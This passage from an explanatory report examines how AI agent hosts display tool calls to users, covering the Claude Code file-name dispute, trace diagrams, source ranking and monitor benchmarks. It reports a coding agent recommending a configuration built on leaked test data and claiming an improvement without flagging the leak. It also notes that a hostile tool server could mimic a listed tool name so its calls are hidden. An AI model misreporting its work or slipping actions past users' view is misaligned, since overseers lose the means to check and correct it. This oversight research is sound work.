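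Unexpectedly, warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, apparently because users took them as a sign of openness. Li and colleagues found that effective warnings interrupt the work and make checking easy, for example by leading straight to the evidence. More than 90% of those who perceived the risk said afterwards that they had become more cautious, though this is again self-reported. Each participant worked in an isolated session, so it is uncertain how long an interrupting warning would stay effective. People who saw one every day could start to click it away like any other prompt.

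## How much to show, and to whom

Most users only glance at logs, and many click through approval prompts, so what they notice depends heavily on what the host application shows by default. Its designers can choose among three broad approaches or combine them.

| Design | What the user would see in the travel task | Best case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything by default | Both calls and both results, including `total_rows` | Evidence of a mistake is in view while the user can still stop the agent | Long tasks produce more text than anyone can read |
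| A summary that opens into the full record | "Searched expenses, sent 1 email" | There is little to read, and the details are a click away | The user needs a reason to click |
| Selection by software | "The total covers 3 of 5 expenses" | The user reads one line, and it is the right one | If the software misses the problem, the user sees nothing |

### Everything by default

Few designs suit a short task better than this one. The record of the travel task has four entries, which a user could read in under a minute. The user, rather than a designer or program, decides which entries matter, though the host would still have to mask passwords and other secrets.

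The full record of a longer task can take hours to read. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, collected 100 real coding sessions, each up to the point where the user objected to something the agent had done. The sessions averaged about 54,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, and the longest had about 327,000. At three quarters of a word per token, the average is about 40,000 words, which would take nearly three hours to read at an ordinary pace if it were all prose, and code and program output take longer.

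*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that length is only part of the difficulty. A supervisor has to keep track of the agent's plan, its tools, their inputs and its exchanges with other agents, all of which arrive quickly and in different places. The paper also argues that people lose the skills they need for checking as they hand over more of the work. It calls for developers to build in deliberate pauses and displays that help users regain their grasp of a task. It is a position paper and doesn't test those remedies, but it identifies a limit of full display, since a page of database output is little use to someone who no longer remembers what the database should contain.

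### When Claude Code replaced file names with counts

In early 2026, Anthropic moved Claude Code from the first design towards the second. The coding agent had named each file as it read it, but after an update it instead showed a line such as "Read 3 files (ctrl+o to expand)". On 11 February, WXLCKNO shared *Claude Code Is Being Dumbed Down* (2026) on the forum Hacker News, where it drew 393 comments. The Register, a technology news site, covered the dispute five days later.

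Briefly's *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it*, a summary of The Register's report, says users wanted to see file names so they could check security, audit a conversation later, see at once whether the agent had the right context, and stop a mistaken run before it wasted tokens. One developer told Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team that they had often seen from the names that the agent needed more context, and had saved thousands of tokens by interrupting it.

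A chief technology officer in the same discussion with bcherny explained more precisely when the names matter. In a large company's code, files containing the word "payment" can belong to quite different parts of the business. This user watched the first few seconds to check that the agent had picked the right part, then turned to other work. Verbose mode, a setting that shows more output, was not a substitute for showing the names.

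The change was harder on a user who relies on a screen reader. Sighted people can glance at a collapsed line and decide whether to open it, but a screen reader either reads text aloud or skips it. This user could no longer tell what the agent was reading without turning on verbose mode, which also added output from subagents.

Anthropic defended the change as a way to "simplify the UI" so that users could focus on file edits and the output of commands and MCP tools. Cherny said that Claude now worked for longer and used more tools than when the product was new. He wanted good defaults for most users and plenty of customization for the rest. Anthropic changed verbose mode to show file paths for reads and searches, without the model's full thinking text, but did not restore the names for everyone. Cherny also promised better subagent output in the next release. Some users were unimpressed that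 verbose mode now showed less than before.

The names were still one keypress away, which satisfied the standard of full transparency, but users had lost the chance to notice a problem without looking for it. "Read 3 files" looks the same whether the agent has opened the right files or the wrong ones, so it gives users no reason to press the key. A better summary keeps the detail that would look different if the agent had gone wrong. For Claude Code, that could be the first file name and a count of the others, and for the travel task, it would be "3 of 5 expenses" instead of `search_expenses`.

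The people who complained were the ones who used the file names, so we can't tell from the thread what most users wanted. Anthropic may well have been right about the majority. bcherny said a separate change hid the model's thinking text because "most people don't look at it". But a display that few people open can still be valuable. Few people expand a chatbot's trace, but those who did showed everyone else that Grok was searching for Elon Musk's views.

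Claude Code also collapses calls to MCP tools whose names are on a fixed list, according to Amplifying's *claude code hardcoded vendors*, an analysis of the program's code. Calls to unknown tools stay visible, which is a cautious default. However, the program checks only the tool's name and not the server's, so a hostile server could presumably get its calls collapsed by using a name from the list.

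### A diagram between the summary and the log

Users who open the record can see a diagram instead of a raw log. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Trace2Flow, which makes such a diagram from a finished run. Each box is a step that opens to show its inputs, settings and output, and the arrows show where data went next.

Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed finished runs and judged whether the agent had completed the task. In some sessions they had a chat window with the prompt, a progress checklist and the agent's answer, and in others the diagram as well. In both, they could inspect the agent's output, such as its spreadsheets. Every run contained an error, either in the prompt or in the agent's work.

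| Task | Error | Correct judgements, chat only | Correct judgements, with diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen job applicants | The agent took a fictional place to be in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sort news articles | The prompt swapped the destinations of two groups | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| List books | The prompt left out the sheet for non-fiction | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Add new customer reviews | The agent read the old reviews but didn't filter them out | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
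| All sessions | | 7 of 23 (30%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

This is better evidence for displaying an agent's steps than the Magentic-UI studies, because everyone in those had a trace. The size of the benefit is very uncertain. In the study's statistical model, the diagram multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 14, but the published standard error gives a 95% interval from roughly 2 to 105. None of the runs was correct, so someone who distrusted every run would have had a perfect score, and the study can't show whether the diagram also made people reject good work.

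The diagram helped most when the error changed the diagram's shape. For example, one participant saw two branches writing to two sheets and concluded that a third was missing. The diagram helped less when the error was inside a step. The travel task would probably be one of these harder cases, because its diagram would show a search followed by an email, and the user would have to open the search to find `total_rows`.

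How people used the material also mattered. Those who looked only at the agent's output judged correctly in 1 of 10 sessions. One of them counted three CVs in the folder and three entries in the spreadsheet, and assumed the task had worked. Both sessions in which people looked only at the diagram ended in a wrong judgement. People who compared sources, such as the prompt and the output, were right in 17 of 23 sessions. More careful people may have been more likely to compare sources, so these figures don't prove that telling everyone to do so would work equally well.

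A language model draws part of the diagram from the record, so the diagram is an interpretation and could contain mistakes. Wu and colleagues refined and checked the software on the same tasks they used in the study. They also compared it with a chat window rather than a readable log, which might have narrowed the gap.

Participants then did a related task, either by editing and rerunning the diagram or by writing a new prompt. They succeeded in 17 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 13 of 23 with a prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. Nine preferred to adapt the diagram, six preferred to edit the old prompt, and five said it depended. People with experience of workflow software tended to prefer the diagram, as did those who had only a small change to make. But 17 of the 20 participants found the diagram helpful for reviewing.

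### Builders' views of what users want

Many designers assume that developers need details and everyone else needs a summary. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at one large technology company who had built systems of cooperating agents. One thought developers need to see inside a system to isolate a bug, while users gain more from a clear explanation of how it works and its pros and cons. Another thought it was too early to give users broad transparency.

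Others disagreed. One wanted step-by-step traces for both developers and users, so that either could jump to the point where something happened. Another would show agents' exchanges as a group chat or a diagram, depending on how the agents worked together. A third thought it mattered more to tell users what the tool can't do than to show them the steps.

These are builders' opinions about users, and five of the 13 weren't in technical roles. The other evidence doesn't suggest that users' needs divide neatly by profession. The people who protested about Claude Code were largely developers, and Anthropic had decided that most of them would be better off with a summary. In the Trace2Flow study, 13 of the 20 participants had no recent experience of workflow software, yet most of the group found the diagram helpful for reviewing. Seven specifically valued being able to open individual steps.

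Timing may be a better guide to how much to show a user than their job title. While an agent works, a user needs the few details that would justify stopping it. Afterwards, they need the evidence for the answer, and in a dispute they need the whole record. One builder told Naik and colleagues that "usually people don't care until it is relevant for them". A host that keeps only a summary can't show them the full record when they need it.

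### Ranking the evidence behind an answer

An agent may consult five sources but rely mainly on one. *Visible Reasoning* (Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues, 2026) proposes filtered decision logs that show users which one mattered most. A panel beside the answer gives a short rationale, lists the tool results in order of influence and labels each one high, medium or low. Separate software calculates the order from the record, so users don't have to trust the agent's own account of its sources.

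The software converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how similar two embeddings are. Each tool result then gets a score:

```text
score = 0.40 × similarity to the final answer
      + 0.30 × average similarity to the model's reasoning steps
      + 0.20 × share of those steps with a similarity above 0.30
      + 0.10 × 1 / (1 + number of those steps)
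```

The reasoning steps here are those linked to that result in the record. If a result has no linked steps, the software drops the two middle terms and changes the other weights to 0.80 and 0.20. In one demonstration, an agent suggested a job as a policy analyst to a fictional mathematics student. The student's social media profile had no linked reasoning steps and a similarity of 0.68 to the answer, so it scored 0.80 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 1, or 0.74. That put it first, ahead of the student's projects (0.66) and grades (0.60).

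The user can exclude a source and run the agent again. Without the social media profile, the agent suggested a job as a data scientist. Rerunning is the most useful part of the design because it tests a source's influence, whereas the score only measures resemblance. Anbalagan and colleagues say that the scores don't show cause.

If tool results are ranked by resemblance, a search result containing a false figure scores higher when the agent copies that figure, and it may be labeled "high". In the travel task, the expense search would rank first because it is the only source for the total. The second page would have no score because the agent never fetched it.

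The researchers checked the ranking by removing either the top or the bottom source in three demonstrations. In all three, removing the top source changed the answer more. For the career advice, removing the top source produced an answer with a similarity of 0.72 to the original, compared with 0.91 when the bottom one was removed. Three cases with invented data are weak evidence, though, and the check used the same kind of similarity as the ranking. The sources' scores can also be nearly tied. In an investment example, the four sources scored between 0.66 and 0.70, yet only the first was labelled "high".

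Filtered decision logs were tested on users only for approval. Fifty people, half of them professionals in AI development and half students, tried the three demonstrations in guided sessions. At the end, 46 of them (92%) gave a thumbs up when asked whether the ranking had helped them "understand and trust" the recommendation. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure whether anyone caught a wrong answer, so a display that produced false confidence could have received the same approval. The researchers call the evaluation formative and plan a controlled comparison.

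### Letting software choose what the user sees

Unlike ranking, which still shows every source, selection hides most of the record. A monitor program, usually a second language model, reads the record and shows the user only the choices they should have had a say in. In the travel task, one such choice is whether "March" means the month of travel or the month of payment.

Sun and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentMonBench, to find out how well models do this. It has three sets of 100 examples:

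| Set | What the monitor receives | What it has to find |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | A program, and its specification with several requirements deleted | Choices in the code that the specification no longer settles |
| SilentSwap | A specification, and a program with five altered behaviours that still passes its tests | The five changes |
| FeedbackTrace | A real coding session, cut off just before the user objected | The decision that the user should have been asked to confirm |

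FeedbackTrace is the closest to a user's situation. The monitor has to name the decision and cite the steps in the record that show it. When eight models read the plain history, they cited at least one of the right steps in 34% to 55% of the sessions. For three of the models, the average fell from 67% in the shortest third of the sessions to 42% in the longest third, so selection works worst in long sessions, where users need it most.

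Sun and colleagues improved the results with an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. Ordinary software, not a language model, groups the record into requests, actions and responses and links related activities before the monitor reads it. With the graph, the models cited a correct step in 37% to 61% of the sessions, and the average in the longest third of sessions rose to 53%.

All those sessions contained a decision that warranted the user's attention. To measure false alarms, the researchers took 50 of them, added 50 sessions without such a decision, and asked three models to tell them apart:

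| Monitor | Decisions flagged, plain history | False alarms, plain history | Decisions flagged, with graph | False alarms, with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 88% | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 40% | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 36% | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna missed little because it flagged nearly everything, which hardly amounts to selection. GLM-5.3 with the graph was the most discriminating. Suppose a user relied on it for 100 sessions, of which 10 contained a decision they should know about. The 10 is an invented figure, since the real share is unknown:

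```text
10 sessions with such a decision:    5.4 flagged,   4.6 missed
90 sessions without one:            14.4 flagged,  75.6 quiet
```

Of 100 sessions, about 20 would raise an alert, and roughly a quarter of those alerts would be justified. Almost 6% of the other 80 would still contain a decision the monitor missed, compared with 10% of all sessions at the start, so the absence of an alert should reassure the user only a little. The screen looks the same whether the agent did nothing questionable or the monitor missed it, so a user who sees only the selected steps has no reason to start checking. A miss does much less damage if the user can still open the full record and the host displays how much it left out, for example "1 of 212 steps shown".

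More evidence wouldn't have prevented these misses. When the researchers examined the same three models' failures on FeedbackTrace, the steps that showed the decision were always in the text the monitor had received, but the models had failed to recognize their importance. The models ran with reasoning off or set low, so they might do better with more reasoning.

The benchmark may also overstate how well monitors perform. Its target decisions come from objections that users made, so users had noticed each decision without a monitor's help. A monitor would be most valuable for catching decisions that users never notice, but those could be harder to find.

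Monitors can catch things that an agent's report leaves out. Researchers connected a monitor to OpenAI's coding agent Codex and ran each of five tasks once with it and once without. In one task, 8 of 80 extra training examples came from the data reserved for testing. Without the monitor, Codex recommended the configuration that used these examples and reported an improvement of 3.3 percentage points. With the monitor, it traced the examples, told the user about the leak and kept the original configuration. The researchers had adapted all five tasks from known problems, so the results show that the monitor can help but not how often. Nobody has yet tested whether users of this monitor make better decisions.

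Selection has worked better on narrower questions. The model in Yan's experiment, which only had to judge individual actions, caught all the overreach, but people still approved almost half of it. Even a monitor that missed nothing would leave the user to judge what it flagged, so it would need to show the evidence along with the alert.

### Legal duties

Neither the EU's AI Act nor Singapore's guidance on agents currently obliges a host application to show end users individual tool calls.

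The AI Act comes closest to requiring such a display in its human oversight duty, which applies to high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize it, people in charge of such a system must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret its outputs, and intervene or override it. They must also stay alert to their own tendency to accept its suggestions. A trace of tool calls could help a company meet that duty, but the Act doesn't specify what to display. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such frameworks offer little guidance on whether a person can realistically do all this at every decision.

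The Act's 2024 text also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and their providers to give instructions to the organizations that use them. People who deal directly with an AI system must normally be told that it is one. None of these provisions gives the person who typed "Mail the total to Dana" a right to see the tool call that sent the email.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet either. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. An agent that adds up travel expenses would probably fall outside them even then.

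Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, is voluntary, including anything it recommends about displays. MCP's recommendation that hosts show a tool's inputs before a call isn't binding either, but it is more specific about what to show than anything in the AI Act.
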